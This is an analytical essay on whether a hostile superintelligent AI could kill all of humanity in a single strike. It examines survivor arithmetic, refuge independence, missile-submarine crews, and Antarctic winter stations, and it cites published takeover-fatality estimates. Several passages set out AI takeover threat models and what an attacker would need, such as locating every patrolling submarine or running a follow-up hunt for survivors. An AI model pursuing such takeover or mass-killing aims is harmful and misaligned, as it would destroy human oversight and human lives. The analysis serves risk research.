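# Refuges and isolated populations as limits on a single worldwide strike

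## What complete coverage of humanity would require

Some people who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence think that a system far more capable than humans could end all human resistance with a single strike on the whole world at once. For complete coverage, the strike would have to kill every living human, not only people in cities but also submarine crews, the winter staff of Antarctic stations, islanders, peoples who refuse contact with outsiders, and anyone in a shelter. Residual survivors are the people still alive after the first strike has taken full effect.

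The best-known version of the claim comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, a machine with at least the breadth of human intellect, would kill everyone. Yudkowsky writes that losing a conflict with such a system looks at least as deadly as everybody on Earth dropping dead "within the same second". That sentence describes the minimum severity of defeat and does not predict that the deaths would be simultaneous, though readers have often taken it as a picture of the event. He does expect that nobody would survive. Earlier in the essay, he counts any future with survivors as one in which somebody had solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the aims its makers intend.

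*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) asks three questions of any extinction risk: how it starts to cause damage, how it grows to global scale, and how it reaches everyone. This section concerns the third, which answers to the first two do not settle. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same point about AI. People live far apart, some depend on modern infrastructure much less than others, and some could adapt after institutions had gone. An AI that wrecked every global institution would still need another way to kill the survivors. The analysis is conceptual and assigns no probabilities.

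### Decisive strategic advantage

The usual term for the lead such a strike presupposes is "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a level of technological and other advantages that lets an AI achieve complete world domination. *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014) opened an online discussion of the chapter on this idea, and participants looked for historical cases. One suggested the Spanish conquests in the Americas, in which a few hundred men defeated empires of millions. Others answered that epidemics and large numbers of local allies explained much of the Spanish success. The same participant also suggested the first years of the atomic bomb, when only the United States had it. The reply was that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its army and most of its factories in 1941 and 1942. These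 are forum comments, and they did not settle the argument. Still, both examples concern domination of other people, which would not have required killing all of them.

Domination and destruction can each occur without the other. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction, because a ruler may also have to be safe from every present and future attack. An AI could kill everyone and perish in the process without ever holding a decisive strategic advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes an actor that uses such an advantage to stop all rival AI programmes by threat or military force, which requires no mass killing if the threat works.

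### Three goals and what each demands

Accounts of AI takeover often fail to distinguish between the goals of killing everyone, killing everyone who could resist, and taking control while leaving most people alive. These goals require very different coverage.

An attacker trying to kill everyone would have to reach every person, including hermits. If it only needed to kill those who could resist, it could ignore a small forest people with no means of harming it. But those who could resist include some of the hardest people on Earth to reach, above all the crews of missile submarines. These crews belong to a second-strike force, a set of nuclear weapons placed to survive an attack and retaliate. Success at this narrower goal would depend mainly on who survived and what they still had, not how many there were.

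AIs may be able to take control without a strike. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt defines takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power by means other than honest trade with humans, and treats the death toll as a separate matter. He guesses that, given a takeover, about half of the people now living would die in expectation, and that there is about a 25% chance of literal extinction, counting any extinction the takeover causes within 300 years. He attributes about 15 points of that 25% to later industrial expansion that makes the planet unlivable. He gives the takeover itself only about a 5% chance of killing everyone, where industrial expansion has not already done so. His estimates therefore put very little probability on extinction from a worldwide strike.

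John Clark Levin disagrees about how likely the different death tolls are. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, he argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, and that an AI would then either lose or exterminate them to remove the threat. He therefore considers the death of half of humanity a narrow target, much as most airliner accidents kill nobody and many of the rest kill everyone on board. He gives 29% to extinction or a tiny remnant in zoo-like captivity, 8% to a toll between 1% and 99%, and 63% to a toll below 1%. These figures include futures without a takeover; given a takeover, he expects about 89% of people to die. Both sets of numbers are personal judgments, and both men say the subject is speculative. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) instead builds rough prior odds from classes of comparable events, and finds that the expected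 degree of AI control over the world far exceeds the odds of human extinction. Freitas Groff calls the exercise non-academic and asks readers not to treat the result as final.

An attacker might also have a reason to avoid complete coverage even if it could achieve it. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* (TAI stands for transformative AI) examines Yudkowsky's scenario and concludes that an AI which killed everyone in today's world would probably doom itself. Data centres run on power from grids that people operate and repair. Their specialised chips last about five to seven years, and replacements come from one of the world's most complicated supply chains, in which much of the know-how is held by particular engineers. The people who keep power, chips, networks and data centres running would die with everyone else. An AI could practise their jobs beforehand, but humans would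 notice an AI running its own chip factories much more easily than they would notice it lying about its aims.

The argument holds only for an AI with long-term goals and without a working replacement for those people. Yudkowsky rejects the second condition because he thinks a sufficiently capable system would have little trouble making itself independent of human infrastructure. A reader of the AI Impacts post objected, with some justification, that it overlooks obvious partial remedies available to an AI seriously trying to solve the problem. The argument still constrains the timing of a strike, since the strike becomes attractive only after the replacement works, and the preparations would be large and physical.

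### The arithmetic of a small miss

If a strike misses a fraction *m* of a population of about 8.2 billion, it leaves about 8.2 billion × *m* survivors, which can be a large number even when *m* is tiny.

| Share of people missed | Share killed | Residual survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 82 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9999% | 8,200 |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.99999% | 820 |
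| 1 in 1 billion | 99.9999999% | about 8 |

Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND makes the point in the second row in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, while arguing that people are too numerous and too scattered to be easy to wipe out. To bring the expected number of survivors below one, the strike has to miss fewer than one person in 8.2 billion. If each person's survival were an independent matter of chance, a miss rate of exactly one in 8.2 billion would still leave at least one person alive about 63% of the time. A 95% chance of leaving nobody alive would require a miss rate of about one in 160 billion.

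But real people live in villages, crews and households that tend to escape or die together. An average of 820 survivors could therefore mean one intact community of that size, hundreds of solitary people who never find each other, or a one-in-ten chance that a community of 8,200 survives whole. The table does not distinguish these cases, but the difference determines whether the survivors reach a minimum viable population, the smallest group with a stated chance of lasting a stated time. Because people tend to survive in groups, the analysis also has to consider places rather than individuals.

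### Independent refuges and common causes

A refuge, in the broad sense this question needs, is a place that makes survival of a global catastrophe much more likely, whether or not anyone built it for that purpose. Many writers use the word more narrowly; EA Forum's *Refuges* limits it to structures designed for the task. But a remote island with no shelter on it may also make survival much more likely.

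If an attacker independently reaches each of *n* refuges with probability *p*, the chance of reaching all of them is *pⁿ*. With a 90% chance at each, an attacker would have about a 35% chance of reaching all of ten refuges. With a hundred refuges, the chance would fall to about one in 38,000, and on average ten would escape. A 95% chance of reaching all hundred would require about a 99.95% chance at each. The protection comes from the number of refuges and the independence of their failures, so no single refuge has to be strong.

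A hundred refuges offer far less protection if their failures are not independent. Suppose that half of the time a common cause defeats every refuge at once, and that the other half of the time each refuge falls separately with probability 80%. Any one refuge still falls 90% of the time, but the chance that all hundred fall is about 50%, compared with one in 38,000 if the failures were independent. If a common cause accounts for every failure, all hundred fall together 90% of the time, and having more than one refuge adds no protection.

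Refuges can fail from a common cause as ordinary as dependence on the same air, harvests or fuel ships, however far apart they are. Surface independence, a refuge's ability to keep people alive without air, food or energy from the Earth's surface, can therefore matter more than distance. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the same pattern in ordinary institutions, where reliance on shared models or infrastructure can turn separate failures into correlated ones.

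A more careful calculation drops the assumption of independence and uses the probability that a refuge survives *given* that everyone outside it has died. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a study of space settlements, uses this conditional probability to calculate the fall in the risk of losing the whole population, which equals the probability of the disaster multiplied by the chance that the separate group survives it. The formula is exact, but the difficulty lies in estimating the second number, which can be far lower than the refuge's record in lesser emergencies would suggest. According to the same study, separation protects only against specified mechanisms, and only where the separate group has its own reserves and can renew them itself.

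An intelligent attacker may itself be the common cause. In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Beckstead (2015) classes runaway AI with alien invasion as "overkill", because such a powerful hostile force would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors. If he is right, the exponent in *pⁿ* hardly matters. But he spends only two sentences on the argument, and they assume the overwhelming capability that is in dispute. They also concern the destruction of survivors after an attack, and don't address whether a first strike could leave none.

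If an attacker has two independent tries at each refuge, each with a 90% chance of success, it reaches any given refuge 99% of the time and all ten about 90% of the time. Repeated attacks can therefore make up for incomplete coverage, provided that the attacker still works and can tell whom it missed, and that the survivors have not used the time between attacks to hide or strike back. Some accounts openly rely on a follow-up phase, in which the attacker searches for and kills survivors, which implies that the first strike would miss people. One ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, includes such a phase.

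### Four kinds of isolation

A group is isolated, and so hard to reach, when distance, a barrier, secrecy or refusal of contact separates it from other people. Distance protects an Antarctic station or a remote island, but less so whenever a ship or aircraft arrives. A barrier such as rock, concrete or deep water can protect people from a danger quite close by, but only while they stay behind it. Secrecy protects a group only until someone reveals the secret. Beckstead gives the example of a bunker that the US government built for members of Congress under a resort in West Virginia. A journalist exposed the bunker, and it is no longer in operation.

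Some peoples choose to refuse contact, sometimes because of past violence. Beckstead cites an estimate by the advocacy organisation Survival International of more than 100 "largely uncontacted" peoples, and notes that the term is disputed because outsiders have met most of them at least once. Their isolation keeps out many infections, but it also leaves them vulnerable to diseases that others resist, and it depends on outsiders leaving them alone.

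Many groups have several kinds of protection. A submarine on patrol is protected by distance, its hull and its secret position, but it loses most of this protection when it returns to port. An assessment of any group therefore has to consider both what would break its isolation and how long its people could last without outside supplies. Groups with stronger physical barriers often cannot last as long. Beckstead reports that American nuclear submarines can stay under water for more than 90 days and that shelters generally hold no more than about a year of food. Isolated peoples have no hull or blast door, but they already live without outside supplies.

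## Missile submarines on patrol

A ballistic missile submarine is a nuclear-powered boat that carries long-range nuclear missiles and stays hidden underwater for weeks at a time. An attacker would have to reach its crew even if the attacker did not want to kill everyone.

### Why states keep them at sea

Nuclear weapons deter an attack only if some would survive it. Silos and air bases are fixed, and adversaries know where they are. One missile with several separately aimed warheads can threaten up to ten silos, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute yearbook. Bombers on the ground are vulnerable too. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones destroyed seven Russian Tu-95 bombers at two air bases, according to satellite images cited in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026).

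A submarine on patrol has no fixed location to target. Kristensen and Korda write that the wish for a secure second-strike force is perhaps the most important reason all nine nuclear-armed states keep renewing their arsenals. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* that about 970 of the roughly 1,770 deployed US warheads are on submarines. Submarines have been Britain's only way to deliver nuclear weapons since 1998.

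### Boats and people

Six states operate such boats. Pakistan is still developing and testing its sea-based weapons.

| State | Missile submarines | Usually on patrol |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | 8 to 10 at sea |
| Russia | 13, of which about 11 available | not published |
| United Kingdom | 4 | at least 1 |
| France | 4 | at least 1 |
| China | 6 | about 1, nearly all the time |
| India | at least 2 | 1, occasionally |

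The number of American submarines on patrol is the best documented, but it depends on what one counts. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that eight to ten American boats are at sea at any time, with four or five of them on "hard alert" in their patrol areas. They also report 30 to 36 patrols a year, averaging 77 days each, which works out to six to eight boats on patrol on an average day. The estimate of eight to ten may include boats that are at sea for training or travelling to or from a patrol area.

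Russia's number is the most uncertain. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that one boat of each of its two classes is usually out of service for repair or refuelling, but the number of boats in service is a poor guide to how many are on patrol. Russia's 12 missile submarines made three patrols in 2005 and none in 2002, according to the Federation of American Scientists article *Nuclear Weapons Reassert Russian Might, Sort Of*. In the 1980s the Soviet fleet had made 50 to 100 a year. Kristensen (2009), in *U.S. Strategic Submarine Patrols Continue at Near Cold War Tempo*, counted 31 American patrols in 2008, more than those of Russia, France, Britain and China combined.

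An American Ohio-class boat has a crew of 155, the figure used in Turchin and Green's *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017). A French boat has about 110, according to Newsday. If the other navies' crews fall between those two sizes, six American boats, one British and one French would hold about 1,150 people. Ten American boats, three Russian, and one each from Britain, France, China and India would hold about 2,600. The true number on a given day probably lies between these totals, or about one in every three to seven million people alive.

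Nuclear-powered attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines, would add to this. Turchin and Green put the number of nuclear submarines of all kinds at sea at any moment at 35 to 70, but call this a guess because navies keep the number secret. At 100 people a boat, that would be 3,500 to 7,000 people. Their summary table, however, lists ten boats and about 1,000 people, which fits missile submarines alone.

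Each American missile submarine has two crews, who take turns at sea. Of the fleet's about 4,300 crew members, roughly a fifth to a third are on patrol at any given time. The rest are ashore and would be as exposed as anyone else in their home towns.

### Food and repairs, not fuel

A submarine crew would face other limits before its reactor ran out of fuel. An Ohio-class boat serves for two 19-year cycles with one refuelling between them, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs*. The Columbia class, its planned replacement, will never need refuelling. The reactor also powers the equipment that makes oxygen and fresh water from seawater.

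Food runs out much sooner. American patrols average 77 days, and the longest by an Ohio-class boat, in 2014, lasted 140 days. Many patrols now include exercises and an occasional port visit, so a patrol is not always one continuous dive. Turchin and Green put the longest known time under water at about three months. French missile boats can stay submerged for about 60 days, according to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

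Most boats would also be partway through a patrol when a catastrophe struck. If a boat sails with 90 days of food for a 77-day patrol and the strike comes on a random day, the crew would have between 13 and 90 days of food left, or about 50 on average. Rationing and fishing would stretch that, but the crew would be looking for supplies within months.

The next limit is maintenance. Submarines need dockyards to clean their hulls, stop corrosion and replace worn parts, and after a global catastrophe the dockyards might have no workers. Spare parts on board cover routine faults but not major ones. Turchin and Green estimate that a submarine could last at most about five years without an overhaul in port, even if it sat still in deep water, where its engines would wear more slowly than on a military patrol. They add a third limit, the chemicals that remove carbon dioxide from the air, though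 they expect newer methods to ease it.

### Turchin and Green's proposal

Alexey Turchin, a researcher on extinction risks, and Brian Patrick Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, proposed deliberately using submarines as refuges. A submarine already has its own power, air and water, a strong hull and an unknown position, all of which designers of refuges try to provide, and it can move away from danger. Rock warms by about 25°C for each kilometre of depth, so deep bunkers get hot, whereas seawater carries away the heat of a submarine's reactor. Turchin and Green set out eight options, from doing nothing to using a fleet that does not yet exist.

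| Option | People | Time without the surface | Cost (US$) | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military submarines as they are | about 1,000 | 3–4 months | 0 | now |
| Same boats with more women, seeds, books and tools | about 1,000 | 4 months | 1–100 million | 2020 |
| One retired submarine, rebuilt | 100–300 | 6 months | about 1 billion | 2025 |
| One new, purpose-designed boat | 200–500 | 2 years or more | 2 billion | 2030 |
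| One very large "Ark" | 2,000–5,000 | 10–100 years | 20 billion | 2040 |
| Fleet of about ten | 2,000–5,000 | 2 years or more | 100 billion | 2040 |
| The same fleet, each boat with a "port island" | 2,000–5,000 | 50 years | 200 billion | 2040–2050 |
| Future high-tech boats carrying embryos | none stated | hundreds of years | none stated | after 2050 |

Turchin and Green describe their costs as preliminary, and some of them look low. Their text puts the Ark at up to 100 billion dollars, five times the figure in their own table. They estimate two billion dollars for a new refuge boat, but Kristensen and colleagues report that the US Navy expects to pay about 9 billion dollars for its second Columbia-class boat and 16.1 billion for the first, which includes the design costs of the whole class. A refuge boat would not need missiles, but it would still need a reactor, a pressure hull and one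 of the few shipyards able to build such boats, and the first Columbia is already 17 months late.

The case for carrying seeds, tools and manuals is stronger, because they are cheap, weigh little and would not interfere with a boat's military work. But they would not extend a patrol much, so the second row shows a gain of no more than a month.

Turchin and Green's longer endurance estimate for an Ohio-class boat assumes that supplies replace its 24 missiles, which weigh 59 tonnes each. At 5 kilograms per person per day, the 1,416 tonnes would last 155 people almost exactly five years. Today's boats have only 20 working missile tubes, so the same swap would give about four years. A boat converted this way would no longer be part of the second-strike force. An armed boat on patrol has no room for these supplies, and no navy has yet rebuilt a missile submarine as a refuge.

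Men far outnumber women on these boats. The US Navy opened its submarines to women in 2010, and Turchin and Green cite 50 chosen for Ohio-class boats in 2016, spread over many crews, though more serve now. The imbalance would limit genetic variety as well as births. With *m* men and *f* women, a population loses genetic variety as fast as an evenly balanced group of 4*mf*/(*m* + *f*) people would. If a crew of 155 had ten women, that figure would be about 37, below the threshold of 50 that Turchin and Green cite for avoiding serious inbreeding in the short term. They propose making half of each crew female, which they think would turn 20 to 60 existing submarines into refuges at little extra cost. Until then, they conclude, current submarines would serve as refuges "only incidentally, and not very effectively".

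Home ports are a second weakness. All fourteen American boats use two bases, one on each coast, and France's four share a single base. A crew that wanted its usual spare parts, dry docks and warehouses would have to return to one of a few bases worldwide. Those bases would probably have suffered with the rest of the country, and they are military targets in any war. Boats that were thousands of kilometres apart when the strike came would therefore depend on the same few sites a few months later. Turchin and Green's "port islands", remote and uninhabited places with docks, stores and farmland, are meant to solve this, but they are among the most expensive items on the list.

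Every crew would eventually have to surface. *Aquatic refuges* proposes that the boat wait, send out probes to learn what has happened, look for other survivors, and only then search for a place to land. This plan works only if some land can still support people and the danger passes before the food runs out. An ordinary patrol might outlast a danger of a few weeks, but it would not outlast one of several years, even if the reactor kept running.

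Turchin and Green estimate that submarines would have a 1 to 10% chance of securing human survival, depending on the event. They also point out that in most plausible catastrophes, more people would survive on land than at sea.

They distinguish two kinds of AI attack. In the first, a malicious program turns the world's robots and drones on people. The attack would stop when power and factories failed, and submarines in remote deep water might outlast it. In the second, the attacker is a hostile superintelligence, which they class as "always overkill". Like Beckstead, they assert this without arguing for it. The two cases differ in whether the attacker can keep going after the first strike, which matters because submarines protect their crews only for a limited time.

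### Infection can come aboard before departure

A submerged crew is cut off from infections ashore, but a virus already on board when it sails can spread quickly. COVID-19 spread this way on two aircraft carriers in 2020. In March, sailors on the American carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* began to fall ill about two weeks after a port visit in Vietnam. Around 1,270 of the crew of about 4,800 eventually tested positive, and one died. Weeks later, more than 1,000 of the roughly 1,760 people on the French carrier *Charles de Gaulle* caught the virus.

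In October 2020 British newspapers reported more than 30 COVID-19 infections in the crew of HMS *Vigilant*, one of Britain's four missile submarines, during a visit to an American base. The two aircraft carriers are poor guides to the risk on patrol because a carrier has far more contact with the shore than a patrolling submarine. *Vigilant* is a closer comparison, but its crew fell ill in port. Navies responded by isolating and testing crews before departure.

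Those outbreaks are also weak evidence of what a deadlier disease would do, since COVID-19 killed very few people of sailors' age. Even so, a crew's safety at sea depends partly on when it last had contact with land. Boats leave at different times, so the risks to their crews are a little more independent than their shared ports would suggest.

### When nobody is left to give orders

A crew that survived would have to decide what to do with its missiles, and navies differ on what it may do without orders.

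Britain has the best-known arrangement. Each new prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each missile submarine, and the crew keeps its copy in a safe. The commander may open it only after concluding that the British government no longer exists. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, one check has been whether the BBC's Radio 4 is still on the air. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened, so the public does not know what any of them ordered. Former officials and historians describe four main choices: retaliate, hold fire, use the commander's own judgement, or place the boat under an ally's command.

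Other states tie a launch to a living official. In the United States only the president can order one, and Congress does not have to approve it, as PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Weapons Authority and Command and Control* explains. If the president dies, the power passes down a line of succession. In France a strike also needs the president's order, according to Defense-Aerospace. Kristensen and colleagues report that Russia's president, defence minister and chief of the general staff are believed to hold the briefcases used to authorise a launch. Either the minister or the chief must co-sign the president's order. Russia also reportedly still has Perimeter, a Soviet system built to pass on launch orders if the leadership has been killed.

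If a strike killed every person in these chains, an American or French crew would have working missiles and no lawful order to fire them. A British crew would have instructions left by a dead prime minister. Neither procedure was written for a catastrophe with no obvious attacker. Retaliation assumes that the crew knows which country attacked, but a crew that has lost contact may know only that the radio has gone quiet. Whether a launch would harm an AI is a separate question. The crew could also decline to fire, look for other survivors and try to keep its own people alive, but no navy has published orders for doing so.

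### Whether the oceans will become transparent

All of this depends on submarines staying hidden. Some analysts expect better sensors, large numbers of uncrewed vehicles and faster data processing to make the oceans "transparent", meaning that navies could routinely find submarines that now escape detection. Roger Bradbury and colleagues at the Australian National University argued in 2020 that this was likely by the 2050s, even allowing for countermeasures. Navies appear to disagree, judging by their spending. The United States plans to spend nearly 130 billion dollars on its Columbia-class programme, and the last of the missiles designed for those submarines should stay in service until 2084.

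Sceptics reply that the sea is vast and noisy, that such forecasts go back to the Cold War, and that submarines improve too. Kristensen and colleagues expect the Columbia class to be much quieter than the Ohio class, because an electric motor rather than mechanical gears will turn the propeller.

There is little public evidence on whether missile submarines can be tracked on patrol. In 2009 a French and a British missile submarine collided in the Atlantic. According to StrategyPage's *French and British Nuclear Weapons*, neither crew realised what it had hit, and the two navies worked it out only afterwards by comparing notes. That suggests such boats were hard to hear even at very short range, but it is one accident from 17 years ago. Kristensen and colleagues record two cases that point the other way. Britain's defence secretary said in 2023 that his country was tracking Russian submarines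 in the North Atlantic, and in September 2025 Japan's navy spotted a Russian missile boat in a strait near the Sea of Japan, the first time it had seen one of that class there. Neither case shows that anyone can follow a whole fleet.

An attacker aiming at complete coverage would need to find every submarine on patrol. Finding one now and then has military value, but a single missed American boat would leave 155 survivors and, on average, about 90 warheads. Having several boats at sea makes a miss more likely as long as the attacker has to find each one separately. A breakthrough in sensing would remove that protection because it would work against every boat at once. Those who doubt that submarines will become easy to detect have the stronger case about publicly known sensors. But that case covers human navies over the next decade or two, and it gives much less assurance about an adversary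 far better at science than any navy.

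## Antarctic stations in winter

An Antarctic station goes into winter with at least a year's supplies, whereas a submarine crew with no port to return to would need food within months. For much of the winter, neither ships nor aircraft can reach the station. In the southern winter of 2020, at least 1,000 people lived at 38 stations, an average of about 26 per station, according to *An exploration of the political, social, economic and cultural factors*, a review of how world regions first reacted to COVID-19. The total is close to the lowest estimate for missile submarine crews on patrol.

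Around 4,000 people work in Antarctica in a normal summer, and nearly 74,000 tourists visited in 2019–20, according to *It's just that uncertainty that eats away at people*, a study of expeditioners' lives during the pandemic. Ships and aircraft come and go throughout the summer, so people there would have little isolation if a strike came in January. In June there would be only about a quarter as many workers, but they would already be cut off.

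### Who stays

The U.S. Antarctic Program's *2025-2026 Science Planning Summary* puts 253 people at the three American stations for the winter of 2026. Most other crews are much smaller. Adnkronos' *Isolati a -80°C nel buio totale* reports 12 people at the French-Italian station Concordia, and National Geographic's *Coupée du monde* gives about thirty for France's Dumont d'Urville. At China's new Qinling station, 32 builders stayed through one winter to finish the interior, according to People's Daily's *Building a modern Antarctica research hub*.

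| Station | Winter crew | Length of winter season |
|---|---|---|
| McMurdo (United States) | 188 | about 5 months |
| South Pole (United States) | 45 | about 8½ months |
| Qinling (China) | 32 | not stated |
| Dumont d'Urville (France) | about 30 | March to November |
| Palmer (United States) | 20 | about 6 months |
| Concordia (France and Italy) | 12 | 9 months |

These six stations hold about a third of the people on the continent in winter. McMurdo's period of isolation is short because a few flights usually land in August or September, but the stations in the interior get none. Scott (2026) reports in *Earth's Coldest Temperature in 14 Years Recorded at Antarctica's Concordia Station* that no plane can reach Concordia in winter and that its nearest neighbours are 600 kilometres away at Russia's Vostok station. The temperature at Concordia fell to −84.1°C on 18 July 2026.

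Other stations have close neighbours. New Zealand's Scott Base is three kilometres from McMurdo. Several countries have bases on King George Island, off the Antarctic Peninsula, and one of them, Chile's Escudero, has now stayed open for two consecutive winters. A researcher who wintered there sampled snow on a nearby ice dome with help from the Chilean navy and the Uruguayan base, according to OvejeroNoticias' *Concluye Expedición Científica Antártica de invierno y comienza la campaña estival* (2026). The 38 stations therefore form fewer than 38 separate groups, and neighbours can both rescue and infect each other.

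### Why a station would fail

Antarctic stations are not independent of the surface, because they draw their air from outside and get nearly everything else by ship or plane. At the South Pole, waste heat from the engines that generate electricity also heats the building, as The Antarctic Sun's *Fuels* explains. *South Pole Electrical Infrastructure*, on the winterer's blog brr.fyi, describes three lines of defence for heat, light, water, communications and cooking, and the large amount of fossil fuel burned to keep them running. The backup systems protect the crew if a generator breaks, but not if the fuel runs out.

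The South Pole's fuel tanks hold more than 450,000 US gallons (1.7 million litres), and the station receives about that much each summer, so full tanks last roughly a year of normal use. If deliveries stopped for good in mid-February, when the winter season begins, the crew would get through that winter and most of the following summer. Strict fuel saving might carry them into a second winter, but probably not to the end of it. Much of their food is stored in unheated steel structures under the snow, as IceCube's *Week 27 at the Pole* shows, so it would stay frozen when the power failed, but the people would not last long without heat.

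In January 2026 a tanker brought McMurdo about 5.5 million gallons of fuel, all the station needs for two years (Cannon, 2026). The station keeps these reserves because planners worried about a missed delivery. In 2007 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warned that an iceberg could block the tanker and that the station could not yet store enough for a second year. By 2013 McMurdo could store about 13 million gallons, which The Antarctic Sun (2013) counted as two years' supply for the whole American programme. A fuels supervisor told the trade magazine Ground Support (2019) that the tanks could hold three years' worth, including one year's as a contingency, with a large delivery every other year.

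The figures don't quite agree. At the rate implied by the 2026 delivery, 13 million gallons would last more than four years. Consumption may have fallen, or the delivery may have been a top-up. If the supervisor is right, the station would have between one and three years of fuel left, depending on when the tanker last came. A stranded winter crew could make it last longer, because aircraft were the continent's heaviest users of fuel in 2013 and none would be flying.

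McMurdo might run out of food first. It gets food once a year, and 98% of it is frozen, according to Foodservice Equipment & Supplies. Most of the food is for the summer, when the station averages 952 people. If a ship brings exactly one year's food at the start of February and everyone eats the same amount, the food left when the summer staff leave in mid-March would feed the 188 winterers for a little over two years.

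Smaller coastal stations would have a similar margin. The Australian Antarctic Program's *It takes a lot of cargo to feed and shelter an Antarctic Station* (2025) lists about 32 tonnes of food in the November 2025 delivery to Davis station. At two kilograms per person per day, that would feed 44 people for a year or 22 people for two, minus what the summer staff ate. Australian stations also grow lettuce and tomatoes indoors, but the program describes these only as additions to the winter stores. Coastal crews could hunt seals and penguins, as early expeditions did, but most of the penguins leave for the winter, and inland crews would have nothing to hunt.

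If permanently cut off, the South Pole station would probably fail during its second winter, and the better-stocked coastal stations after two or three years. An accident could make a station fail much sooner. On 23 January 1952 a fire destroyed Port-Martin, the first French station on the Antarctic coast. Nobody was hurt, but the men lost everything. Seven of them spent the next winter in an annex built for four and went home in January 1953. They survived because they had a second building and a ship came for them. The Australian Antarctic Program now keeps emergency food containers at each of its continental stations in case the main store burns down. A crew with no prospect of relief would use up its spare shelter and food and be unable to replace them.

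The survivors' other option would be to leave. Tractor convoys haul fuel more than 1,000 miles (1,600 kilometres) from McMurdo to the Pole. One convoy took 24 days and delivered about 100,000 gallons, according to The Antarctic Sun. If McMurdo still had drivers and fuel to spare, its crew could bring the Pole's people to the coast in summer. Crossing the Southern Ocean would be much harder. Most traffic to Antarctica passes through a handful of cities in Argentina, Chile, South Africa, Australia and New Zealand. If nobody in those cities survived to send a ship, the survivors in Antarctica would need one already in Antarctic waters.

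### Colds as a test of isolation

Common colds give a rough measure of how well winter isolation works. *Common colds in Antarctica* (Allen, 1973) is based on symptoms that men at several British bases recorded between 1968 and 1970. They caught colds at a rate of 2.1 per man per year during the summer relief periods, when ships and aircraft called, and 0.1 during isolation, excluding the first month. At Halley Bay, none of the 31 men caught a cold in the winter of 1969. A ship arrived on 3 February 1970 carrying men who had recently been ill, and within three weeks 23 of the 31 had colds.

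Allen's isolation figure rests on only eight colds, six of them from a single outbreak that Allen, Bradburne and colleagues (1973) describe in *An outbreak of common colds at an Antarctic base after seventeen weeks*. The last aircraft left the base on Adelaide Island on 18 March 1969, leaving 14 men for the winter. Nobody had a cold for 17 weeks. On 14 July, while two men were away with dog teams, one of the remaining 12 fell ill. Others fell ill one after another over the next two weeks. According to the paper's summary, six men had colds, but the detailed results list eight with symptoms, including one who may only have overexerted himself in the cold air.

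Nothing had arrived from outside, so the infection must already have been at the base. Laboratory tests found no virus or bacterium that could explain it. Ten volunteers in England received nasal secretions from the sick men, and one developed a doubtful cold. However, the samples had spent ten weeks on a ship at 4°C, and no one tested for antibodies to rhinoviruses, the most common cause of colds. Allen and colleagues concluded that a virus had probably persisted in the men or their surroundings.

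Later work supports the first possibility. *Persistent parainfluenza virus shedding during isolation at the South Pole* (1981) reports that throat swabs from the winter of 1978 yielded parainfluenza viruses, which cause colds and croup, throughout eight and a half months of isolation. Both sick and healthy people carried the viruses, and illness broke out after 10 and 29 weeks. Isolation protected these crews from new infections but did not always clear the ones they brought with them.

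Long isolation might also weaken resistance to disease, which would make rescue or contact with other survivors dangerous. A test at McMurdo in 1976 found little effect. Over 36 days, 39% of 64 men finishing six months of isolation reported colds, compared with 43% of 136 newcomers, according to *Rhinovirus infections in an isolated antarctic station* (1989). The isolated men were adults who had been exposed to many colds before they went south, so the result is weak evidence about communities isolated for generations.

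### COVID-19 and quarantine

During the COVID-19 pandemic, national Antarctic programmes cut their work to little more than keeping stations running, and required new staff to quarantine and take tests before travelling. Staff left cargo for 72 hours and disinfected it before handling it. Visitors making deliveries had no direct contact with station crews. None of the roughly 1,000 people at the 38 stations caught the virus during the winter of 2020. The winter closure helped keep the virus out, but no published comparison separates its effect from that of the rules.

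The first recorded COVID-19 outbreak on the continent came in December 2020, after the summer season had opened, at Chile's Bernardo O'Higgins station on the Antarctic Peninsula. By 22 December, 36 people had tested positive: 26 from the Chilean army and 10 civilian maintenance workers. Reported cases eventually reached 58, according to *How the COVID-19 pandemic signaled the demise of Antarctic exceptionalism* (Liggett, Frame and colleagues, 2024). Summer arrivals probably brought the virus by sea. Three people also tested positive on a Chilean navy support ship with a crew of 208, which had sailed in the area between 27 November and 10 December. Nobody fell severely ill or needed evacuation to South America, according to *Detection of SARS-CoV-2 in Wastewater Associated with Scientific Stations in Antarctica*.

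According to Liggett and colleagues, the next outbreak came a year later, in December 2021, at Belgium's Princess Elisabeth station in Dronning Maud Land, on the opposite side of the continent from O'Higgins. Sixteen of 25 researchers, all fully vaccinated, tested positive seven days into their expedition. They had travelled through South Africa, and the variant was presumably Omicron, which was then spreading fast. Quarantine therefore kept the virus off the continent for most of 2020 and, as far as is recorded, prevented any new outbreak for nearly all of 2021. It failed twice, both times in summer, when new people were arriving.

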